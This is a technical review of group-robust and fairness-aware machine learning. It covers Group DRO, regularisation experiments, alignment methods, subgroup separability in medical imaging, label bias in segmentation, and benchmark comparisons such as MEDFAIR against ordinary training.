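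Noisy labels further increase the number of examples needed. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies groups that share the same best rule but have some labels flipped at random. If the noise level is fixed, a single group needs only about d/ε examples. G groups need additional examples on the order of G/ε², unless learning each group separately takes fewer. The additional examples are needed to check the model in each group. If 25% of a group's labels are wrong, confirming that a model is within one percentage point of the best means distinguishing a 25% error rate from a 26% one, which takes on the order of 10,000 people from that group.

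Diana and colleagues show that the difference between a group's training error and its error on new people is at most of order √(d log n / n), where n is the number of people in the group. The size of the smallest group therefore limits the guarantee for the worst-off group, even if the whole data set is very large.

### Why large networks escape the guarantees

Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. Large ones can also fit every training example almost perfectly, which makes Group DRO ineffective. Each group's training loss is then close to zero, so the group weights almost stop changing, because each update multiplies them by about e^0 = 1. The gradients are also close to zero, so changing the weights would have little effect. Ordinary training also reaches near-zero loss on every group, which is optimal under both objectives. The model still works better for new people from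 some groups than from others, but the training losses no longer reflect this.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that usually show each bird against its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" give a misleading clue.

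The groups combine an attribute with a label, such as men with blond hair. On a task with two labels, the worst group's error rate is therefore the highest of the false positive and false negative rates across both values of the attribute. Lowering it limits both kinds of error but, unlike equalised odds, doesn't require either rate to be the same for both values.

They trained each model with standard settings and then with stronger regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One form of regularisation adds a large penalty on the size of the network's weights. The other, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data. The table shows the worst group's test accuracy.

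| Task | Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Large penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Large penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

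Under standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but brought no improvement on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brought no improvement under those settings. Regularisation increased Group DRO's advantage over the ordinary model on every task. Regularisation without Group DRO did not help, since the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. A model that can't fit all its training data must make some errors, and the objective determines which groups they affect. With early stopping, the ordinary model correctly classified 7.1% of the worst group's training pictures, compared with 74.2% for Group DRO. Group DRO's average test accuracy in those runs was at most 3 points lower than the ordinary model's.

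Even with a large regularisation penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 1,000 gets 0.06, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

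### Simpler methods and later changes

Giving every group the same fixed weight is easier than adjusting weights during training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights produces the same model as the robust objective, although finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. For other losses, there may be no such set. They construct an example in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. In their experiments, sampling all groups equally often came within 6 points of Group DRO on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, it was 13 points behind Group DRO and slightly worse than ordinary training.

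Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) viewed balancing more favourably in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They balanced classes and groups by discarding or reweighting examples, and matched the best existing methods with faster training and no additional settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. But choosing models by worst-group accuracy is not enough by itself. Sagawa and colleagues chose their ordinary models this way too, and those models still reached only 64% on Waterbirds.

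A method that takes even less compute reuses an encoder trained in the ordinary way and retrains only the predictor, which in these networks is the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) does this on data with equal numbers from each group. It reports significantly better results when those data were not in the original training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the usual explanation. An ordinary encoder learns features that predict the label in every group, such as the shape of a bird, but the last layer relies too heavily on shortcuts such as the background. Retraining makes the last layer rely less on the shortcuts and more on the features that work in every group.

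If that explanation is right, the worst-off group can gain even if the representation keeps information about the background or a patient's sex. Alignment assumes that this information must be removed. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that on medical data the method can improve accuracy for the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading shortcuts.

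A group's training sample may not represent the group well, a problem the original Group DRO wasn't designed to handle. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to train for the worst group and also for the worst plausible change within each group, measured by Wasserstein distance.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues address a conflict between Group DRO and differentially private training, which limits how much any one person can influence the model. Private training does this partly by capping each person's gradient, which can undo the extra weight that Group DRO gives to a small group. Their algorithm instead draws more examples from heavily weighted groups and adjusts each group's cap to preserve the privacy guarantee. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier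 private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. Very small groups remain a problem because the privacy guarantee limits how much a group can contribute to each update.

### Why the best model for the worst-off group may keep a gap

Group DRO aims to minimize the worst-off group's error, which doesn't necessarily produce parity. In the milder version of the coin example, the best model for the worst-off group has error rates of 0% and 20%, while equalizing the error rates would raise both to 50%.

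Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro prove more generally in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) that a model with equal loss across groups is never better for any group than the model with the lowest worst-group loss. If policy requires equality, they suggest starting from the latter model and deliberately worsening predictions for the better-served groups. In the example, a system that knew everyone's group could flip 20% of the answers for group 0, giving both groups an error rate of 20% instead of 50%. If there is an equal-loss model that can't be improved for one group without harming another, training for the worst-off group reaches the same losses without an explicit equality constraint.

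Diana and colleagues tested methods for protecting race and sex groups at the same time on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. A method that forces error rates to be equal gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%. Their own method gave the worst-served group an error rate of about 32.5% and the best-served about 29.5%, so every group did better than with equal error rates. These rates were measured on the training data, so they show how well each method optimised its goal rather than how it would perform for new defendants.

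Training for the worst-off group can still make a model much less accurate for other groups. On data about crime rates in US communities, the same method left the highest mean squared error of any group just under 0.02. The error for mostly white communities, which had been the lowest at 0.005, rose to slightly below that level.

The worst-group objective also depends only on the highest group error rate. A model with error rates of 15% and 15% scores the same as one with 15% and 5%. Martinez and colleagues therefore consider only models where one group's error can't be reduced without increasing another's. Diana and colleagues offer a second algorithm that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. The cap can apply to false positives alone. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Lowering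 that rate to 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and lowering it to zero gave 44%. Without overall error in the objective, a model could reach a false positive rate of zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

Martinez and colleagues also derive what the group weights do to a single prediction. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best predicted probability for an input x is

Σ q_g p_g(x) r_g(x) / Σ q_g p_g(x)

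where p_g(x) is how common x is in group g and r_g(x) is the chance of illness for members of g with that input. Suppose a kidney reading is equally common among older and younger people, and 20% of the older people and 60% of the younger people who have it are ill. Equal weights give a prediction of 40% for everyone with that reading. Raising the younger group's weight to 0.75 gives 50%, which is closer to the truth for younger patients and further from it for older ones.

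The weights matter, and the groups' interests conflict, only where x occurs in both groups and the chance of illness differs between them. Inputs that reveal group membership reduce this conflict because the model can give each group its own prediction. Exact alignment removes that option by making the groups' feature distributions identical.

### When one group takes all the weight

The group with the highest loss isn't always the one that can improve most. In the earlier example of two groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, suppose that 29% of the second group's labels are wrong at random. Even the best possible model would then have a cross-entropy loss of 0.60 in that group. The algorithm still keeps raising the group's weight, which passes 98% after ten updates, but this doesn't lower the group's loss. The first group's loss might have fallen to 0.05 with more weight, but it could instead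 rise as high as 0.60 without making the worst-group objective any worse.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure among hospital patients who have had different tests. Some combinations of tests predict the outcome poorly, and Group DRO concentrates weight on the patients who had them. The paper's remedy, taken from Agarwal and Zhang (2022), is to compare groups by excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for it. In the example above, the excess is 0 for the noisy group and 0.15 for the other, so the weight moves to the group that can still improve.

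Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss in advance, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and measuring their losses on patients held out from training. If an estimate were too high, a badly served group would seem to have no room to improve, so they subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups. On three medical data sets, their system cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with other leading methods. The use of excess loss may not explain all of the improvement, because the system also uses a form of conditional alignment, pulling the representations of patients with the same label towards a common point, whichever group they belong to.

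Using excess loss has its own drawback, because it allows a high loss in any group whose data are poor. Training stops prioritizing a group with wrong labels or uninformative tests, even though its members may still be the worst served.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't need an estimate of what is achievable, which is to minimise the average of the k highest group losses instead of the single highest. If four groups have losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 2, the objective is 0.7. No group then gets more than half the weight, so training can't focus on one outlier alone. The worst-off group is less protected, because a gain for the second-worst group counts just as much.

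### Protecting groups that nobody recorded

Group DRO requires each person's group label during training, which many services don't collect. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least some minimum share of the population, such as 10%. The average loss in any such group can't exceed the average among the 10% of people with the highest losses. Keeping that average low therefore keeps the average loss low for every group of at least that size, whoever its members are.

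They use a smoother version of this idea, which minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

for a threshold η. With η = 0.5, people with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1.00. Training ignores the first person and concentrates on the third. As η approaches the highest losses, fewer and fewer people count.

The guarantee comes from considering every reweighting of the population within a certain chi-squared distance, which measures how far the weights are from equal. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, Hashimoto and colleagues use a distance of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for α = 0.1. A distance of 1/α − 1, or 9, would cover every such group, because singling out a group never requires multiplying anyone's weight by more than 1/α. Their bound is therefore looser than necessary.

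Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems built from about 366,000 tweets in African-American or Standard American English. Online workers used the systems to retype tweets from one dialect or the other, then rated the systems. The researchers combined these ratings with a simulation of users leaving over time. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for Standard American English. Because the workers were assigned a dialect to type, the test measures how well the systems handle each dialect rather than how its own speakers would react.

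The method can't distinguish a neglected minority from errors in the data. If 10% of patients have the wrong diagnosis on file, they may have the highest losses, and training will then concentrate on reproducing those mistakes. Statisticians usually discard outliers to protect a model, but this method gives them more weight. The bound is also loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few members with very high losses, because training then helps those people instead of the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

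### Overlapping groups

A model can work well for women and for Black people but badly for Black women. To account for such overlaps, Diana and colleagues divide each group's weight equally among its members, then add up each person's shares from all the groups they belong to. Suppose a data set has 1,000 Black people, 5,000 women and 500 Black women, and the groups' weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. A Black woman's weight is then 0.0003 + 0.00004 + 0.001 = 0.00134, while a white woman's is 0.00004.

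Adding groups takes little extra computing time, since the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of G. But groups that combine attributes make the results less reliable, because each combination is smaller than the groups it combines. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) studies the case where each group has a rule in the model class that makes no errors on it, though different groups may need different rules. Its error bounds depend on the VC dimension of the family of groups rather than the number of groups, so even a very long list of groups can be manageable if simple rules define them.

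### Robust optimisation inside an adversary

Some methods combine the two families. The stroke-diagnosis system of Sha and colleagues joins Group DRO to an adversary. In *On the Fairness ROAD*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2024) introduced ROAD, which applies robust weights to the adversary's loss. They did so because a fairness measure averaged over everyone can hide local differences. For example, a lender could approve equal shares of men and women overall while favouring men among applicants under 30 and women among those over 60.

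In ROAD, the adversary predicts each person's group from the model's prediction. Standard adversarial training raises the adversary's average loss, whereas ROAD gives more weight to the people whose group the adversary identifies most easily. Training therefore focuses on hiding group membership where the model's predictions reveal it most. A temperature setting controls how unequal the weights can become, and at a high temperature ROAD behaves like standard adversarial training. On three standard data sets, ROAD achieved better combinations of accuracy and local fairness than competing methods at the same level of overall fairness.

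ROAD doesn't need anyone to define the local regions in advance, just as Hashimoto and colleagues' method doesn't need group labels. ROAD gives more weight to people whose group the adversary can easily guess, whereas Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher prediction loss. The people ROAD protects most may therefore not be those for whom the model is wrong most often.

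## Which causes of a gap can alignment remedy?

Whether alignment helps depends on why group membership is associated with the label in the data. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) distinguish three causes and derive a limit on what alignment can do about any of them. They then test alignment on medical images after adding each cause.

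Early fairness researchers used alignment to pursue demographic parity, which exact alignment guarantees. Many later users want the highest possible accuracy for every group. Some will apply the model to people like those in the training data, and others to people for whom a bias in the training data no longer holds. Jones and colleagues consider these later users.

### Three causes of dataset bias

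Jones and colleagues divide the contents of an image into disease features, which the patient's true condition produces, and group features, which group membership produces. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a disease feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a group feature. They call a data set unbiased if group features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease features:

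P(Y | disease features, group features) = P(Y | disease features)

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this equality. Jones and Glocker give a medical example of each.

- The disease looks different across groups (a presentation disparity). If clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, the same disease will look more advanced in their scans.
- The disease is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity). Unequal access to healthcare can have this effect on patients of different races.
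- One group's labels follow a different rule (an annotation disparity). The earlier example was the hospital whose language model labels reports less accurately in some languages.

In all three cases, a model can predict the recorded labels more accurately by using the patient's group. If a disease is much more common among older people, for instance, a faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be a sign of it in an older patient. In ordinary training, a model can therefore reduce its error by inferring the patient's age from the image.

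### The futility argument

The main theorem concerns matched data, meaning training and test data from the same distribution, as when researchers split one hospital's archive at random. It relies on two definitions. Alignment is "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would have put into the representation. It is "harmless" if the aligned representation contains as much information about the test labels as the original input does. With Z₁ for the ordinary representation and Z₂ for the aligned one, the conditions are

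effective: I(A; Z₁) > I(A; Z₂) = 0 in the training data

harmless: I(Y; Z₂) = I(Y; X) in the test data

The argument takes five steps.

1. A representation that reveals nothing about the group can depend only on the disease features.
2. Ordinary training uses the features that help predict the training labels and ignores the rest.
3. If the training data are unbiased, ordinary training therefore ignores the group features, and alignment has nothing to remove. So alignment can be effective only if the training data are biased.
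4. If the test data are biased, the group features contain information about the labels that the disease features lack. An aligned model has lost that information, by step 1. So alignment can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
5. Matched training and test data are either both biased or both unbiased, so alignment can't be effective and harmless at once.

The lower bound on error when base rates differ is one example of the harm in step 4. The new theorem covers all three causes but doesn't quantify the loss. It allows for alignment to raise accuracy only when a model is trained on biased data and used where the bias is absent, and even then it doesn't guarantee a benefit.

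### Do the premises hold?

Step 1 is false in general. Suppose a marker on a scan is dark in ill men and healthy women, and light in healthy men and ill women. This is the earlier coin example, except that the scan also shows the patient's sex. An encoder can combine the marker with the patient's sex and output only whether the patient is ill. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, that output contains no information about sex, even though the encoder needed a group feature to compute it. An ordinary encoder might instead pass both features to the predictor, in a representation that reveals the patient's sex. Replacing that representation with the combined output would be both effective and harmless on matched data.

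This counterexample doesn't show that alignment can raise accuracy, because the ordinary model could already predict perfectly. A simpler version of the theorem still holds. Since encoding can't add predictors, the best unconstrained model is at least as accurate overall as the best aligned one when data are unlimited. But both versions concern accuracy across all groups combined, so neither rules out a gain for a small group that comes with a larger loss for everyone else.

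Step 2 is an assumption about how networks learn, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) took the disease classifiers from the relabelling test described earlier, along with versions trained on the original labels, froze them, and retrained the last layer of each to predict the group. Among models that had learned from the wrong labels, the retrained layer did better on data sets whose images showed group membership more clearly. Among models that had learned from the original labels, its performance was not significantly related to how clearly the images showed group membership, so the researchers concluded that these models don't appear to exploit group information. But the comparison covered only 11 combinations of data set and attribute, and the lack of a significant relationship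 doesn't mean that the models encoded no group information.

Other results suggest that ordinary models encode more than they need. In their comparison of plain and conditional alignment, Parikh and colleagues tried to predict sex among patients with the same label. A new classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 using the representations of ordinary chest X-ray models, but only 0.60 to 0.61 using the same models' risk scores. Base rates differed between the sexes in these data, so the assumption allows some encoding of sex, but much of it was unnecessary for the task. On the oedema task, the mildest setting of plain alignment reduced the AUC for predicting sex to 0.69, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.839 to 0.835.

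*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt step 2. It analyses inputs that mix core features, which determine the label, with background features, which are unrelated to it. It proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, learns the background features too. A unit that starts to respond to one label is active mostly on examples with that label, so each update also adds those examples' background features to the unit's weights. In a linear network, the updates from the two labels cancel out, so the network doesn't learn the background features.

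If group features behave like this background, ordinary training will encode them even when the data are unbiased, and alignment could be effective and harmless on matched data. But it wouldn't raise accuracy on those data. The network Zhang and colleagues study is accurate on new examples from the same distribution and fails only when the background changes.

### Alignment as a regulariser

Jones and colleagues accept that step 2 can fail when a model has too little training data. The model may then learn chance correlations between group features and labels. Alignment could act as a regulariser by preventing this, but they doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large data sets.

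That doubt is less convincing for small groups, which can have few examples even in a large data set. If the disease looks the same in every group, a shared rule lets the model apply what it learned from the large group to the small one. A model that recognises the small group may instead fit a separate rule to its few examples. The 2023 study by Jones and colleagues found indirect evidence of this problem. On one collection of chest X-rays, wrong labels for women also significantly reduced accuracy for men. The researchers believe that the model had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left fewer examples for the men's rule.

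The X-ray experiments by Parikh and colleagues offer some support for mild alignment. At medium strength, plain alignment made errors more even between men and women, leaving an equalised odds gap of 2 points for oedema and 1 for an enlarged heart, compared with 5 on both tasks at the highest strength. But it didn't make the model better at ranking patients. The AUC for the disease fell slightly, from 0.839 to 0.835 for oedema and from 0.848 to 0.845 for an enlarged heart. Each data set had more than 100,000 training images, so the results don't show what would happen with a small one.

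### Subgroup separability

The effect of a biased data set also depends on how easily a model can predict a person's group. Jones and colleagues call this subgroup separability. They measured it by training a classifier to predict the group from the images and computing its AUC on test images.

| Data set | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
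| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Separability matters because a model's prediction for an image x is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, a) P(a | x)

Suppose half of the ill women in a training set are mislabeled "healthy". Among patients whose X-rays clearly show the disease, 100% of the men but only 50% of the women are then labeled "ill". If the image reveals the patient's sex, the model will predict those two probabilities, and many ill women will fall below a threshold of 50%. If the image doesn't reveal the patient's sex, and half of these patients are women, the model will predict 75% for everyone and flag them all.

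This is why wrong labels did the most damage in the earlier relabelling test where group membership was easy to detect. Low separability instead spreads the damage across all groups, which makes it harder to detect because comparing groups won't reveal an error that affects them equally.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found this pattern in a model that detects dense breast tissue on mammograms. They grouped the images by three makes of scanner, which a classifier could tell apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they changed the labels of 30% of patients in the second-densest of four categories from dense to not dense. When they did this to Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the total, the share of dense cases that the model found in those images fell from 92% to 75%. It fell by less than 1 percentage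 point for the other two makes. When they changed labels in a random third of all images, which no classifier could identify, the share fell by less than 1 point in every third.

### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues tested alignment on the same 11 combinations of data set and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each data set by changing the records of ill people in one group. On all four versions, they compared ordinary training, an adversarial method for plain alignment, and the conditional method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues. They trained each method from five random starts on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

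On matched data, where models were both trained and tested on the original data, alignment never clearly improved accuracy for either group. Accuracy fell most where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that the faint signs of group membership in such images are mixed up with the signs of disease, so removing the former damages the latter. If alignment were a useful regulariser, it should have been most likely to help on PAPILA, the smallest data set, which is among those with low separability.

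They then trained on each biased version and tested on unbiased data. The table shows how plain alignment compared with ordinary training.

| Cause | Change to the affected group's ill patients | Result of plain alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Disease looks different | Reduced sharpness in half of the images | Higher accuracy for the affected group where separability was high |
| Disease is more common in one group | Removed half of the patients | Little benefit |
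| Labels follow a different rule | Relabelled half of the patients as healthy | Little benefit |

Alignment didn't help under any of the three biases when separability was low. Combining the results for all three, Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant association between higher separability and better results from alignment. When separability was high, the affected group improved and the other group's accuracy held steady, but when it was low, both groups did substantially worse.

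The result for images that looked different has a plausible explanation. In the training data, every less sharp image came from an ill member of the affected group. An ordinary model could learn that sharp images from that group are less likely to show disease, and would then miss ill people in the test data, where all the images were sharp. Reduced sharpness also helps an adversary identify the group, so alignment trains the encoder to discard it. If the model can't identify the group, it can't apply a special rule to the group's sharp images, so it should miss fewer of its ill members.

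Plain alignment conflicts with the unequal base rates that the second bias creates. Conditional alignment avoids that conflict, but Jones and colleagues found the same trends when they used it.

The weak result for wrong labels is more surprising. If alignment had hidden the group completely, the model would have had to give ill people in both groups the same prediction, such as the 75% in the example above, and most of the damage should have disappeared. The alignment may have been incomplete. Jones and colleagues set the adversary's weight so that the adversary predicted the group no more accurately than guessing from the groups' shares of the data. But Elazar and Goldberg showed with tweets that a new classifier can often find group information that the adversary misses.

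The association with separability is also hard to interpret, because every combination with an AUC above 0.9 comes from chest X-rays and every combination below 0.9 comes from photographs of skin or eyes. The experiments therefore can't distinguish the effect of separability from that of image type or data set size. Jones and colleagues also used one adversary weight for all 11 combinations, and a weight that suits chest X-rays may be too high for a small collection of eye photographs.

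A later study by Parikh and colleagues is more favourable to conditional alignment, mainly because it measures the equalised odds gap, while Jones and colleagues looked for higher accuracy. Both studies found that alignment doesn't make a model more accurate on matched data.

### Wrong outlines in image segmentation

In segmentation, a model outlines an object in an image, and one group's training outlines may be consistently too tight or too loose. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies for this problem, including gradient reversal, in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. To create this bias, they shrank the outlines for half of the women in a data set of 30,000 photographs of faces. They loosened the outlines for artificially tinted cells in a set of microscope images, and for half of the images with darker skin in a set of skin photographs.

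They scored each model by how much its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, measured as the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that at least one covers. The table shows the average overlap and the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Method | Faces: overlap | Faces: gap | Cells: overlap | Cells: gap | Skin: overlap | Skin: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
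| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 5.5 | 91.2% | 4.4 | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| Gradient reversal | 92.4% | 6.7 | 91.8% | 3.7 | 80.3% | 13.9 |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | 92.8% | 6.3 | 91.7% | 3.9 | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| Group conditioning | 96.8% | 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.6 | 85.8% | 6.7 |

Both alignment methods lowered the overlap and widened the gap on faces, but they helped slightly on cells. On skin, they narrowed the gap but also lowered the average overlap, so accuracy for lighter skin must have fallen. The skin results are the least certain because that data set has no single correct outline for each image.

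Group conditioning, the researchers' own method, takes the opposite approach to alignment by giving the model each person's group during training, so that it can learn how the outlines differ between groups. For new images, the model outlines everyone in the style of the group with the more reliable labels, so it doesn't need information about a new person's group. The method depends on at least one group having good outlines and on somebody identifying that group correctly.

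The study also found that wrong labels can make groups easier to separate. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the average features of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that models encode group membership when they learn from biased labels. In such cases, the group information in a representation comes partly from the wrong labels, and removing that information doesn't correct the labels.

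However, the experiment doesn't prove that complete alignment would fail. The adversary received only an average of the features from the encoder's last layer. The models were U-Nets, which also send features from earlier layers directly to the part that draws the outline. Information about a person's sex could reach the output through those earlier features, which the adversary didn't receive.

### What to find out before choosing alignment

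A practitioner first needs to know which of the three causes produced the gap, and the training data may not be enough to identify it. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. For any data set, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well but require different remedies.

Suppose doctors diagnosed a disease in 80% of men with a certain shadow on their X-rays but only 40% of women with the same shadow. The shadow may be a weaker sign of disease in women. The model should then use the patient's sex, and alignment would discard useful information. Or the doctors may have missed the disease in half of the women who had it, and using the patient's sex would repeat their mistake. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as biopsies or the patients' later health. A medical expert must also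 judge which differences between groups are legitimate.

The effect of alignment on accuracy also depends on whether the bias will still be present when the model is in use. If a hospital will use the model on the same kinds of patients and judge it by labels made the same way, it has no reason to expect alignment to raise accuracy. Alignment is more likely to help when the bias will disappear, for example when late referrals made a disease look more advanced in one group and the hospital has since changed its referral policy.

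Separability is the easiest of these facts to check because it requires only a classifier that predicts the group from the images. If that classifier does little better than guessing, the model has little group information to use. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, alignment also did the most harm when separability was low.

Finally, the practitioner needs some labels known to be correct. When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of women with shrunken outlines in the face data from 50% to 75%, the true gap in overlap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but the gap measured against the shrunken outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0. A team that chose its method by the measured gap could have picked one that made the outlines for women worse.

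Correct labels may also make alignment unnecessary. Stanley and colleagues introduced label errors in images from Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of their mammograms. The model found 52% of the dense cases in Hologic images when they set its threshold using the wrong labels, and the same model found 90% when they used correct labels to set it.

As Jones and colleagues point out, anyone with a large unbiased data set could simply train on it. A set of verified labels may be too small for training but still large enough to set a threshold and to check whether an aligned model works better for the affected group than an ordinary one.

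## Do these methods beat ordinary training in direct comparisons?

Large comparisons have mostly found that neither alignment nor Group DRO reliably beats ordinary training. The favourable results come mainly from papers that introduce a method and test it on one or two data sets. Part of the difference may come from how researchers choose which trained models to report.

### Eleven algorithms on medical images

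For the MEDFAIR benchmark, Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical data sets, ranging from 110 brain scans to about 371,000 chest X-rays. They compared ordinary training with ten other algorithms. Three of these were adversarial: the plain alignment of Madras and colleagues, the conditional alignment of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, and a method that reduces the mutual information between the features and the group. The others included Group DRO, oversampling of small groups, and Wang and colleagues' separate heads.

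They ranked the algorithms on each combination of data set and attribute, by the AUC of the worst-served group, the gap in AUC between groups, and overall AUC. No algorithm had a significantly better average rank than ordinary training on any of these measures. SWAD ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC, but its lead over ordinary training was not significant. It averages many versions of the network's weights from a single training run and does not use group labels.

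The statistical test is strict because it has to allow for the number of algorithms compared. With eleven algorithms and 20 combinations of data set and attribute, the test's standard formula requires two algorithms' average ranks to differ by about 3.4 places for the difference to be significant. An algorithm that usually finished two places above ordinary training wouldn't pass. The result is therefore evidence against a large, consistent advantage, but a small one could exist.

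Zong and colleagues also tested the trained models on data from sources not used in training, switching chest X-ray models between two collections and brain scan models between two types of scanner. Again, no algorithm was significantly better than ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on data from the training source ranked below it on data from the new one. This test was even less sensitive, because the two pairs of data sets give at most ten combinations, so average ranks would have to differ by about 4.8 places to be significantly different.

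The alignment result on familiar data is what we would expect from Jones and colleagues' argument about matched training and test data. That argument doesn't apply to Group DRO, which doesn't require hiding group membership.

### The rule for choosing a model

Each algorithm has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight on the adversary. Researchers train a model with each combination of settings, then use separate validation data to choose one of the models. Suppose ordinary training has produced three models, and the majority group makes up 80% of the population.

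| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 76% | 88.8% |
| B | 86% | 82% | 85.2% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 88.0% |

Zong and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a model. The usual rule takes the model with the best overall score, which is A. Minimax Pareto selection first discards any model if another scores higher for at least one group and no lower for any other. It then takes the model with the highest worst-group score, which is B. The third rule, distance to optimal (DTO), takes the model whose scores are closest to the best seen for each group, here 92% and 82%. That is C, which is 2.8 points away, compared with 6 for each of the others.

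They applied all three rules to models from ordinary training. On worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 and the usual rule about 2.5, a significant difference. The models chosen by minimax Pareto selection did not have significantly lower overall AUC.

So a hospital with group labels for its validation data may be able to help its worst-served group without a special training method. The finding also casts doubt on papers that don't state their selection rule. If researchers select models trained with their own method by worst-group performance and ordinary models by overall performance, the new method can look better even if it contributes nothing. Zong and colleagues avoided this by using minimax Pareto selection for every algorithm in their main comparison.

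### Hospital records

Two studies before MEDFAIR reached similar conclusions. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used electronic patient records from three databases, the largest covering 212,140 patients. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for at least a week, or return within 30 days. They compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, worst-group model selection and five versions of Group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives improved on ordinary training, whether for all patients together, the worst-served group or each group separately.

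Worst-group selection helped less here than in MEDFAIR. For predicting deaths in the largest database, choosing models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve AUC for the worst-served group.

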